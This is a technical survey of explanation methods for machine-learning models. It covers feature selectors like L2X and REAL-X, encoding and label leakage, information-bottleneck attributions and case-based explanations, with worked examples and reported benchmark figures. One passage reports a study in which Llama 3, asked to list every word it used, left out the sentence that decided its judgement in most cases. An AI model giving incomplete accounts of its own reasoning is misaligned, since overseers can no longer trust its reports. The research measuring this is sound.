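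Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on a neural network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words. When the network received only the ten words that L2X chose, it gave the same label as before for 90.8% of the reviews. They also showed the ten words to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether the review was positive. The average answer matched the network's label for 84.4% of 500 reviews, compared with 83.3% in an earlier study where people read the whole review. (Reviews that people judged neutral from the ten words went into neither class.) For a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, four of the 49 patches in each image were enough to reproduce 95.8% of its answers.

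These results, impressive in 2018, show only that the label can be recovered from the chosen words. Because the selector receives the whole review, it could classify the review as positive and pick ten positive words, whether or not the network relied on them. People would still guess the label correctly.

L2X also did much worse on harder images. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, tested it on a network that classified photographs as birds or trucks. With 20% of the pixels showing, the network repeated its original answer only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Their own method, which chooses the patches whose removal leaves the most doubt about the output, reached 60%. But the difference is uncertain, because L2X's result varied by about 13 percentage points between runs and theirs by about 6.

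### A number of features that suits the input

A fixed k doesn't suit every input. In the four-row example, one feature settles the output when x1 is 1, but it takes both when x1 is 0. INVASE, a method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, lets the number vary by charging a price for each feature. As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe it, the selector gives each feature its own probability of appearing in the explanation, and training maximises

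E[log q(Y | features shown) − λ × (number of features shown)],

where λ is the price.

Suppose λ is less than 1 bit and the predictor's probabilities are the true ones. At (1,1), the penalty for showing nothing is 1 bit, because half the rows have an output of 1, while the penalty for showing x1 is only λ. At (0,1), the penalty is 2 bits for showing nothing, 1 + λ for showing one feature and 2λ for showing both, which is the lowest. The same is true at (0,0). The best explanation is therefore x1 alone when x1 is 1 and both features when x1 is 0. The user still has to choose λ, but a single value can produce explanations of different lengths.

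*An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces AIM, which also avoids a fixed k during training. AIM gives each feature a weight for every class, so a user can see which words counted towards a label the model didn't choose.

An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when met, almost guarantee the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed anchors in 2018, two years after LIME. A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same output as the input being explained. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. The method samples inputs to find a rule whose precision is very likely above a threshold, such as 95%, and prefers rules with greater coverage.

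For the prediction at (1,1), the rule "x1 is 1" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. The rule "x2 is 1" has the same coverage but a precision of only 50%. Of the roughly 10,000 loan applicants, 700 satisfied the rule about the external risk score and card balances, so its coverage is about 7%. Its precision on those data is 100%. A loan officer can see from these numbers how many other applicants the same explanation fits, which a list of features from L2X doesn't show. For an unusual applicant, though, a precise rule may need so many conditions that it covers hardly anyone else.

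### How the choice of features leaks the answer

The selector and predictor in L2X learn together, which allows them to develop a code. Suppose the selector can show only one feature in the four-row example and does the following:

| Input (x1, x2) | Feature shown | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | x1 = 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | x1 = 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | x1 = 0 | −1/2 |
| (0,1) | x2 = 1 | 3/2 |

Each output now goes with a different shown feature, so a predictor that has learned this table is always right. But x1 is 0 in both of the last two rows, and that value alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output. The uncertainty disappears only because the selector shows x1 in one of those rows and x2 in the other, so the choice of feature leaks the answer.

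Researchers call this fault encoding. A person who doesn't know the code gets a poor explanation. At (0,1), they see only that x2 is 1, so they can't tell that x1 mattered. At (1,1), x2 is also 1 but the output is different.

The theorem about message length doesn't rule out encoding in L2X, because it assumes a receiver who uses only the shown values and not the choice of which features to show. A trained predictor can also use the pattern of zeros, which usually reveals which features the selector left out. In the example, the shown value and the choice of feature together carry 1.5 bits about the output, while always showing x1 would carry only 1 bit.

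Penalizing the selector for each feature it shows strengthens the incentive to encode the output in the choice of features. The selector could show nothing when the output is 1, only x1 when the input is (0,0), and only x2 when the input is (0,1). This code identifies every output with half a feature on average, whereas the honest explanations above need one and a half. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove more generally that if the input determines the class and there are no more classes than features, a jointly trained selector with such a penalty does best by showing at most one feature.

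When L2X was trained to show a single pixel out of 784 in images of handwritten digits, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but a selector that has already recognised the digit can encode it in the pixel's position.

Encoding can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to whether the patient will survive, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can show the more informative image and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

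They tested for this with three artificial datasets of 11 features, in which the sign of the eleventh feature controlled which of the others determined the label. The eleventh feature mattered for every input, but depending on the dataset, L2X selected it for only 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X, a method by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, prevents the predictor from learning a code by training it on random sets of features. A coin toss decides whether to include each feature, so the selector's choices never affect the predictor. The selector then learns to find small sets from which the predictor is accurate.

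In the four-row example, the predictor would receive x1 = 0 alone equally often from (0,0) and (0,1). It would learn to assign equal probability to −1/2 and 3/2, so the code in the table would no longer help it. With a penalty below 1 bit per feature, the best choice for the selector is the honest explanations, which show x1 alone when it is 1 and both features when it is 0.

EVAL-X uses the same idea to test explanations from any method. It trains a separate model on random sets of features and measures how accurately that model predicts the label from the features in each explanation. These are the results for handwritten digits, where a network using all the pixels was 97.8% accurate:

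| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains its selector and predictor together. Comparing the two suggests that most of the improvement comes from training them separately. The comparison with L2X is less fair. For each method, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues used the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping the method's own predictor within five percentage points of the full network. Encoding let L2X meet this criterion with one pixel, so the table shows L2X at its worst setting.

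On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate when it used L2X's explanations. Two radiologists then ranked four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings show that REAL-X picked out parts that make medical sense, but not that a particular model relied on them. In all these tests, the methods were trained on the true labels, so they explained the data. Explaining a black box would require training the same networks on its outputs.

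On the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the eleventh feature for every input. Irrelevant features made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

### Label leakage

Feature attributions can also leak an answer. LIME and SHAP explain one class at a time, giving high scores to features that support it and low scores to features that count against it. In *Don't be fooled* (2023), Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath examine what happens when someone explains each record's true label and keeps only the highest-scoring features.

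Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, given their notes, and is later readmitted. An explanation of the true label keeps the evidence for readmission and leaves out the evidence against it. If the notes say that the patient denies chest pain, the explanation might drop "denies", which could make the chance appear to be 80%. For a patient who wasn't readmitted, it would do the opposite. The shortened notes can therefore predict the outcome better than the full notes, but only because the true label helped to choose the words.

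This leak disappears if we explain the predicted class instead, because the prediction depends only on the input. But the selected features can still make that class look more likely than it is.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath therefore recommend methods that take all the classes into account. They call these methods distribution-aware, and one of them, SHAP-KL, is a Shapley value with a different value function:

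v(S) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y | x_S)],

where the sum runs over the classes y. Apart from the minus sign, this is the number of extra bits it takes to communicate the output to someone who knows only S. At (1,1) in the four-row example, v is −1 with no features or x2 alone, and 0 with x1 alone or both. Adding x1 raises v by 1 in either order and adding x2 changes nothing, so the scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, the same as in the game based on sufficiency.

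They compared ten attribution methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. For each method, they gave a separately trained model a growing share of the top-scoring features and measured how much probability it assigned to the true label. When methods that explain one class at a time were used to explain the true label, the model often assigned that label a higher probability from part of the input than from all of it, and this happened on all three datasets. With SHAP-KL and a faster version of it, this happened only slightly, and on one dataset each. These two methods can't leak on average, so their small excess gives an idea of the test model's own error. The excess for the other methods was larger, so leakage probably explains most of it.

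The case for distribution-aware methods is weaker when the other methods explain the predicted class. SHAP-KL had a better average log-probability than ordinary SHAP on heart recordings (−0.073 and −0.097, where closer to zero is better), but the two were almost equal on retinal photographs (−1.596 and −1.598) and discharge summaries (−0.618 and −0.615). Explaining a single class is also sometimes the goal, as when a chemist looks for the parts of a molecule that stop bacteria from growing.

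### Defining and detecting encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding exactly. An explanation encodes if knowing which features were selected gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. In the four-row example, two outputs are possible when x1 is 0, and knowing that the selector picked x1 settles which one it is. A method that always shows x1 can't encode, because its selection never varies.

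The definition covers several ways of leaking an answer. A method could show a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and their hair colour if it isn't, although neither is related to pneumonia. It could pick the word "terrible" from a negative film review even though the word describes the reviewer's day. Leaving out troponin is also encoding, because the choice of the scan reveals something about the patient that the scan itself doesn't show.

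Puli and colleagues use the definition to assess tests of explanations. They call a test a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

Two older tests, ROAR and FRESH, are not even weak detectors. They train a model on the features that an explanation leaves out, and score the explanation highly if that model predicts the label badly. Puli and colleagues construct an example with three features, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label has a 90% chance of matching a when c is 1, and of matching b when c is 0. An explanation that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 is encoding, because the choice reveals c. But the features it leaves out carry no information about the label, so it gets a perfect score.

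EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. If explanations can be as long as necessary, the ones with the highest score don't encode. If they are limited to one feature, an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. In the example with a, b and c, the encoding explanation leaves a message of 0.64 bits on average under EVAL-X, while always showing c leaves 1 bit. In the four-row example, the code in the table ties at 0.5 bits with always showing x1, which doesn't encode. Longer explanations that encode can also score well. When Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, picked the ten words in a film review that were most typical of the predicted label, EVAL-X was still 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews.

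Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, is a strong detector. It starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice itself:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average mutual information between the choice and the label, given the shown values).

They set α to 20. For the code in the four-row table, the choice carries 1 bit at (0,0) and at (0,1) and nothing in the other rows, which averages 0.5 bits. The score is −0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −10.5, while always showing x1 scores −0.5. An explanation that doesn't encode always scores at least minus the entropy of the output, here −1.5, so a lower score also reveals encoding without comparing it to another explanation's.

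The tests used images made of four patches. The colour on the left determined whether the label depended on the animal at the top right or the one at the bottom right, and the label was positive if that animal was a dog. Higher scores are better, and the threshold for STRIPE-X is −0.69.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
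| Always the bottom-right animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that matters, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, but it ranks two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the bottom-right animal. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below the other two.

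REAL-X failed this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, in every image it showed the animal that mattered and left out the colour. Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still use the colour to decide which animal to show.

STRIPE-X's own weakness is that it relies on learned models to estimate the penalty. In the table, the best explanation loses 0.04 points although its true penalty is zero. The estimated information is off by only 0.002, but α multiplies that error by 20. A smaller α would reduce such errors but also penalize encoding less.

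Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by a sentence that either kept the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They asked it to judge the film and list every word it had used. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The test covered one model and one artificial kind of review, so it isn't evidence of how often newer models do the same, but it does show that asking for a complete list doesn't guarantee one.

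### Newer selectors

A practical drawback of REAL-X is that its predictor must work for any random set of features, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to training the selector and predictor together, but replaces hidden features with random values from the data instead of zeros. This makes it difficult for the predictor to distinguish original values from replacements.

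In the four-row example, random replacements make it unclear which feature the selector chose to show, so the code in the table leaves the predictor with an average uncertainty of 0.59 bits. Always showing x1 leaves only 0.5 bits, so encoding is now the worse strategy.

When features are related, a predictor could learn to detect random values that don't fit the other features. Ellinson and colleagues tested for this and report no leakage, even with highly correlated features.

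Their selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives m times the true value plus (1 − m) times the random one. Training penalises large values of m, lightly at first and more heavily later. This makes training easier, but a small m may not hide a yes/no feature. If m is 0.1, a true value of 1 becomes either 0.1 or 1, and a true value of 0 becomes either 0 or 0.9. A network could learn to recover the true value exactly from any of these four numbers.

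Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, object to partial masks in images for a similar reason: dimming a pixel hides it from a person but barely affects a classifier. They also show that choosing single pixels can be useless as an explanation. An evenly spaced pattern of dots can hide 80% of an image without reducing accuracy, and the person learns nothing about which parts mattered. Their method, P2P, therefore shows or hides whole regions of similar colour and texture. It starts with a small part of the image and reveals more until the classifier reaches the confidence level the user has set, so it reveals less of a clear photograph than of a confusing one.

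P2P is a classifier in its own right, not an explanation of an existing black box. It predicts from the visible regions, but the pattern of blacked-out regions could still encode the class, because the selector receives the whole image and trains together with the classifier.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also describe a 2024 method by Oosterhuis and others that prevents encoding. Its selector picks features one at a time, using only the values of those it has already picked. In the four-row example, it would always start with x1, stop if x1 is 1, and add x2 if x1 is 0. Anyone who sees the explanation therefore has all the information used to choose it. The drawback is that the search has to begin the same way for every input, and the best fixed starting point may be far from the object in a given photograph.

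## Measuring in bits what a prediction needs

L2X and similar selectors either show a feature or hide it. An information bottleneck can let part of the information through, and it measures how much. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the idea in 2000. It replaces an input X with a compressed version Z that keeps what predicts the output Y and discards the rest. The best Z maximises

I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z),

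where β is the price of each bit kept.

In the four-row example, the input carries 2 bits, one for each feature. The rows (1,0) and (1,1) have the same output, so Z can merge them and keep only 1.5 bits, the entropy of the output. For any β between 0 and 1, this Z scores highest, with 1.5 − 1.5β, compared with 1.5 − 2β for keeping the whole input and 1 − β for keeping only x1. As in INVASE's best explanations, Z drops x2 only when x1 is 1.

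### Noise inside a network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put a bottleneck inside image classifiers that were already trained. They chose a middle layer, whose output R is a grid of numbers called activations. Each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a region of the image. They explain one image as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of each activation over many images.
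2. Replace R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε. Here ε is normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation, and the mask λ has a value between 0 and 1 for each activation. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 the next layer receives only noise.
3. Start with λ close to 1 everywhere, then adjust it to minimise the prediction loss plus β times the information let through. The prediction loss is low when the network gives the target class a high probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
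4. Add up the information at each position and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

For an activation that lies z standard deviations from its mean, the information let through is

−log₂(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1] / (2 ln 2) bits.

This quantity is zero when λ is 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1/2, it is 1.18 bits for an activation two standard deviations from its mean and 0.46 bits for one at its mean.

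The formula treats the values in Z as independent and normally distributed, which is generally false. But the error can only make the average over all images too high, so the method gives an upper bound on the mutual information between R and Z. The map for one image is that image's contribution to the bound. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got almost none.

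Because the method changes an inner layer, it needs access to the network and isn't strictly a black-box method.

### What a score of zero guarantees

If a region scores zero, the network doesn't need the chosen layer's activations for that region to make the classification. It still predicts the target class when noise completely replaces them.

The guarantee holds only if the noise leaves the classification intact, which it doesn't when β is too high. In one test on the ResNet-50 network, raising β to ten times its usual setting reduced accuracy to 42.7%. The guarantee applies to positions in the inner layer, each of which draws on many surrounding pixels, so enlarging the grid gives only an approximate map of the image.

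Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that, without noise, the network may still use a region with a score of zero. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, either one may be enough for the label "dog", so the mask can discard the other.

The noise can also make the network more accurate. At the usual setting, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%, because the mask removed evidence against the correct label. For more than a fifth of the images, the map therefore showed evidence for a label that the network hadn't originally predicted. The true label leaks in the same way when LIME or SHAP explains it, and in each case the remedy is to explain the predicted class instead.

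### Tests on images and text

Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 photographs in which a box marked the main object, and measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. On ResNet-50, their method's share was 62.0%, compared with 46.8% for the best of the other methods and 16.7% for random scores. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because a network may recognise an object by something outside the box, such as a locomotive by the tracks.

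A more direct test replaced parts of each image with a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring parts in one run and the lowest-scoring in another. A good map should produce a large gap between the two runs in the probability of the target class. The method's advantage nearly vanished on this test, with an average gap on ResNet-50 of 0.572 against 0.565 for the best alternative. With larger parts, the alternative was slightly ahead.

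The choice of layer matters too. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the bound becomes looser in earlier layers. In a photograph of a broom, the broom disappeared from the map as they moved the noise towards the first layer. Later layers give a tighter bound but a blurrier map. Their method, InputIBA, finds a mask in a deep layer and then searches for a mask on the input that has the same effect there. It takes 24 seconds per image.

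The maps can also mark too small an area. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, showed four physicians maps of 30 lung scans from a study of Covid-19. The physicians mostly preferred the bottleneck's maps to those of Grad-CAM, a common alternative, but the bottleneck's maps tended to understate the relevant area. This follows from the objective, because once part of a lesion is enough to determine the classification, showing the rest uses more bits without improving the prediction.

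In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a 12-layer language model, by adding noise after layer 9. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of words and word pieces from each text and measured how much the original model's probability for the target class fell. They compared the method with LIME and Integrated Gradients.

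| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| The same question, smaller dataset (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

The bottleneck did best on every task except news topics, where no method had much effect, probably because many words in a news story reveal its topic. By layer 9, BERT has mixed information between words, so a word's score may partly reflect its neighbours. Deleting the words themselves is therefore a sensible way to check the scores.

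More recent methods try to avoid the noise or the choice of β. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes NIB, a method for models that combine images and text that uses no random noise. The survey reports that NIB improved explanations of text by nearly 59% over earlier methods and ran about 64% faster. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead builds the bottleneck in during training, so the network learns to work with restricted information. This doesn't help to explain a network already trained without the bottleneck.

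### VIBI

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces VIBI, which needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. Like L2X, VIBI uses a selector and a predictor, and it shows k chunks of the input, such as words or image patches. The selection T should be short but sufficient, so VIBI maximises I(T;Y) − β × I(X;T). With β = 0, the method is L2X.

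I(X;T) is too hard to compute, so VIBI uses an upper bound, which is a constant plus the information that the choice of chunks carries about the input. Training therefore penalises choices that vary between inputs, rather than the information in the chunks themselves. In the four-row example, always showing x1 would incur no penalty. The penalty should discourage encoding, though a small β still allows some.

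Training also uses soft masks, which leave small traces of the hidden chunks. Bang and colleagues tested how much these traces mattered on a network that recognised handwritten digits, with four patches of each image showing. VIBI's predictor matched the black box's answer 94.8% of the time with soft masks, but only 77.5% when the other patches were completely hidden. L2X fell from 95.3% to 65.0%. On film reviews, with five words showing and the rest again fully hidden, VIBI was only slightly ahead of L2X, at 65.7% against 63.8%.

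They also asked people to guess the black box's label for a film review from five words. The guesses matched the label 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's. L2X's study had reported 84.4%, but it used ten words and left out reviews that people judged neutral. In the VIBI comparison, people could answer "neutral", which never matched because the black box only labelled reviews positive or negative.

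### Rate-distortion explanations

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, studies how short a description can be if some error is acceptable. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply it to predictions. They keep the features in a set S, replace the others with random values to get a new input y, and measure the distortion

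D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²].

The explanation is the smallest set whose distortion is no more than a chosen limit.

For the prediction at (1,1), suppose the random values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The distortion is 5/16 if we keep nothing, 1/16 if we keep x2 and 0 if we keep x1. If we allow no distortion, the explanation is x1, but with a limit of 1/16 either feature is enough. The limit applies to the average error, so a set can pass even if a few values of the other features would change the output a lot, whereas a sufficient set allows no such exceptions.

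Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set even reasonably close to the smallest for every model. They therefore use a mask with values between 0 and 1 and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of those values. Their method is much like that of Schulz and colleagues, but it penalises the size of the mask instead of the number of bits.

To test the masks on 50 images of digits and 50 photographs, they started with random images and restored the original pixels in order of importance. When they had restored only a few pixels, the masks' order brought the network's output back towards its original value faster than the orders given by SHAP and LIME. On the photographs, the masks' order was not always the best once they had restored more pixels. The test measures the same distortion that the method minimises, so it mainly shows that the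 approximate search works.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to audio and other data in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. They stress that it looks for a set of relevant features and doesn't estimate how much each one contributes. They warn that noise can create unrealistic inputs, and suggest filling in the missing parts with a generative model. This changes what counts as an explanation in the copied-feature example, where the model outputs x1 and x2 always equals x1. Keeping only x2 and replacing x1 with independent random values gives a distortion of 1/4. With realistic values the distortion is zero, so x2 alone would explain the prediction even though the model never uses it.

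### Shapley values of information

The Shapley value can also divide bits among features. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, define a value function equal to minus the uncertainty that remains about the output:

v(S) = −H(Y | x_S).

For the prediction at (1,1) in the four-row example, the remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits with neither feature known, 1 bit with only x2 known and zero once x1 is known. The contributions are:

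| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| x2, then x1 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Average | 1.25 bits | 0.25 bits |

The ordinary Shapley scores were 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. Both calculations average over the same two orders, so x1's zero comes from using the expected output as the value function. Learning x1 can raise or lower the expected output, but here it reduces the uncertainty in both orders.

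SHAP-KL assigned 0 to x2 because learning x2 leaves the probability of the actual output, 1, at 1/2. But learning x2 rules out an output of −1/2, which reduces the total uncertainty, so x2 gets 0.25 bits here.

Contributions can still cancel with the new value function, because learning a fact can increase uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 90% of patients the label "healthy", and a warning sign reduces the chance of that label to 50%. The uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the sign contributes −0.53 bits if we learn it first. A positive contribution in another order could offset this.

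For their experiments, Watson and colleagues used a different value function, the model's own uncertainty about its prediction, averaged over the unknown features. The resulting scores explain why a model is uncertain. In one film review, for instance, the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" seemed to make the classifier uncertain. In the four-row example, both scores are zero because the model is always certain of its output.

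*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends these scores to forecasts of several quantities. A feature may affect how strongly the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. depend on each other without changing the uncertainty about either one. Scores calculated separately for each hour would not measure this effect.

### What bits leave out

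Scores in bits don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. A positive score from Koenen and colleagues means that a feature makes a prediction more uncertain than average. A 5% risk of default and a 95% risk both have an entropy of 0.29 bits, although only the first applicant is likely to get a loan. In the four-row example, with v(S) = −H(Y | x_S), each feature scores 0.75 bits both at (0,0), where the output is −1/2, and at (0,1), where it is 3/2. The ordinary Shapley scores do distinguish the two predictions. They are −1/2 and −3/4 at (0,0), and 0 and 3/4 at (0,1).

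Entropy also doesn't measure the size of a change. If the output at (0,1) were 1.01 instead of 3/2, every score in bits would stay the same. This matters when the output is a price or a credit limit, but not when it is a class label.

The number of bits also depends on which inputs we consider likely. Suppose x1 equals 1 in 90% of cases instead of half, while x2 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The scores at (1,1) fall from 1.25 to 0.52 bits for x1 and from 0.25 to 0.05 bits for x2, although the model and the input are the same. In the method of Schulz and colleagues, the scores likewise depend on the images used to set the noise, as well as on β and the layer. Bits can therefore be meaningfully compared between two models or two groups of applicants only if these choices match.

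## Similar, influential and contrasting cases

The third family of methods explains a prediction by showing another case and its outcome. The case may resemble the input, contrast with it, or have had a large effect on the model's training.

### Case-based reasoning

These explanations grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps:

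1. Retrieve the past cases most like the new problem.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal by testing it and repairing any faults.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a financial consultant who faces a difficult credit decision, remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. They justify case-based reasoning partly by citing psychological evidence that people use past cases as models when they learn to solve problems, and that experts also rely heavily on past cases. A case should therefore be a familiar kind of explanation.

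When a system reasons from cases, the case it retrieved accurately explains how it reached its answer. A neural network doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction, so a similar case may have had nothing to do with the output. The psychological evidence doesn't settle whether showing a similar case is justified, because it concerns how people solve problems, not how they come to understand a model that works differently.

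### Similarity in the model's terms

The simplest way to choose a similar case is to take the training example with the smallest Euclidean distance to the input. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reports the objection that this describes the data more than the model. It would select the same case for two very different models trained on the same applicants. The distance therefore has to depend on the model.

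In 1999, Caruana and colleagues compared inputs inside the network. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and they measured the distance between two patients x and x′ as

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h(x) is the list of activations in the network's hidden layer and the bars stand for Euclidean length. Two patients are close if the network represents them similarly, even if their ages and symptoms differ. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that Caruana and colleagues gave no detailed results and didn't try the method on users.

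Other researchers keep the original features but give each a weight wᵢ for its importance to the model:

d(x, x′) = √Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

A South Korean group, also in 1999, compared several ways of getting feature weights from a network. One of them, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero in each training example, records how far the prediction moves and averages the results. The resulting weights are the same for every input, although a feature may matter for some and not for others.

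Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculate feature weights separately for each input. They make artificial cases by changing one feature of the input at a time, query the black box on each, and fit a linear model that gives more weight to the closer cases. They then use the sizes of its coefficients as feature weights when searching for the nearest real case. The idea is much the same as that of LIME, published eleven years later, except that here the linear model is used to choose a case. The method needs only the training data and the ability to query the black box.

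One test of the method used a network that predicts blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who had lunch and drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The retrieved case was a man of 70 kg who also had lunch, drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. A short text attributed the second man's lower level to the longer time and the smaller amount. For someone who had drunk nothing, the method identified the amount as the only factor that mattered. This is correct, because the level is then zero whatever the person's weight or sex.

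Nugent and Cunningham judged these explanations convincing but didn't test them on anyone else in this work. Oddly, the explanation for the first man leaves out a 9 kg difference in weight, while the one for another man, who had drunk half as much, includes a 5 kg difference. Weight should matter more when there is more alcohol to dilute, so the local linear model may not have captured the network's behaviour very well.

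Keane and Kenny call a neural network paired with a separate case-based system a twin system. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based system, using the same data and weights taken from the network, finds cases to explain them. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct twin systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether cases made a model easier to understand.

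In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images also looked like sixes but were labelled 0, which suggests that wrong or doubtful labels in the training data caused the error. Someone can check this cause, and a map of the important pixels wouldn't have suggested it.

### How the distance changes the explanation

In the four-row example, the input (1,1) has two equally near neighbours. The row (1,0) has the same output, 1, and the row (0,1) has a different one, 3/2. A reader needs both rows to see that changing x1 alone alters the output and changing x2 alone doesn't.

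Weighting the features can break the tie in either direction.

| Distance measure | Distance to (1,0), output 1 | Distance to (0,1), output 3/2 | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Weighted by sensitivity (1/2 and 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Weighted by local linear coefficients (1/2 and 0, ignoring signs) | 0 | 1/2 | (1,0) |
| Weighted by Shapley scores (0 and 1/4) | 1/4 | 0 | (0,1) |
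| Distance between the rows' Shapley scores | 0.71 | 0.50 | (0,1) |

The sensitivity weights are equal because each feature changes the output by 1/2 on average over the four rows. This average hides the fact that x2 has no effect when x1 is 1. Nugent and Cunningham's local weights capture this and select (1,0). The Shapley score of x1 is zero, so weighting by Shapley scores ignores differences in x1 and selects (0,1) as a similar case, even though its output differs from that of the case being explained.

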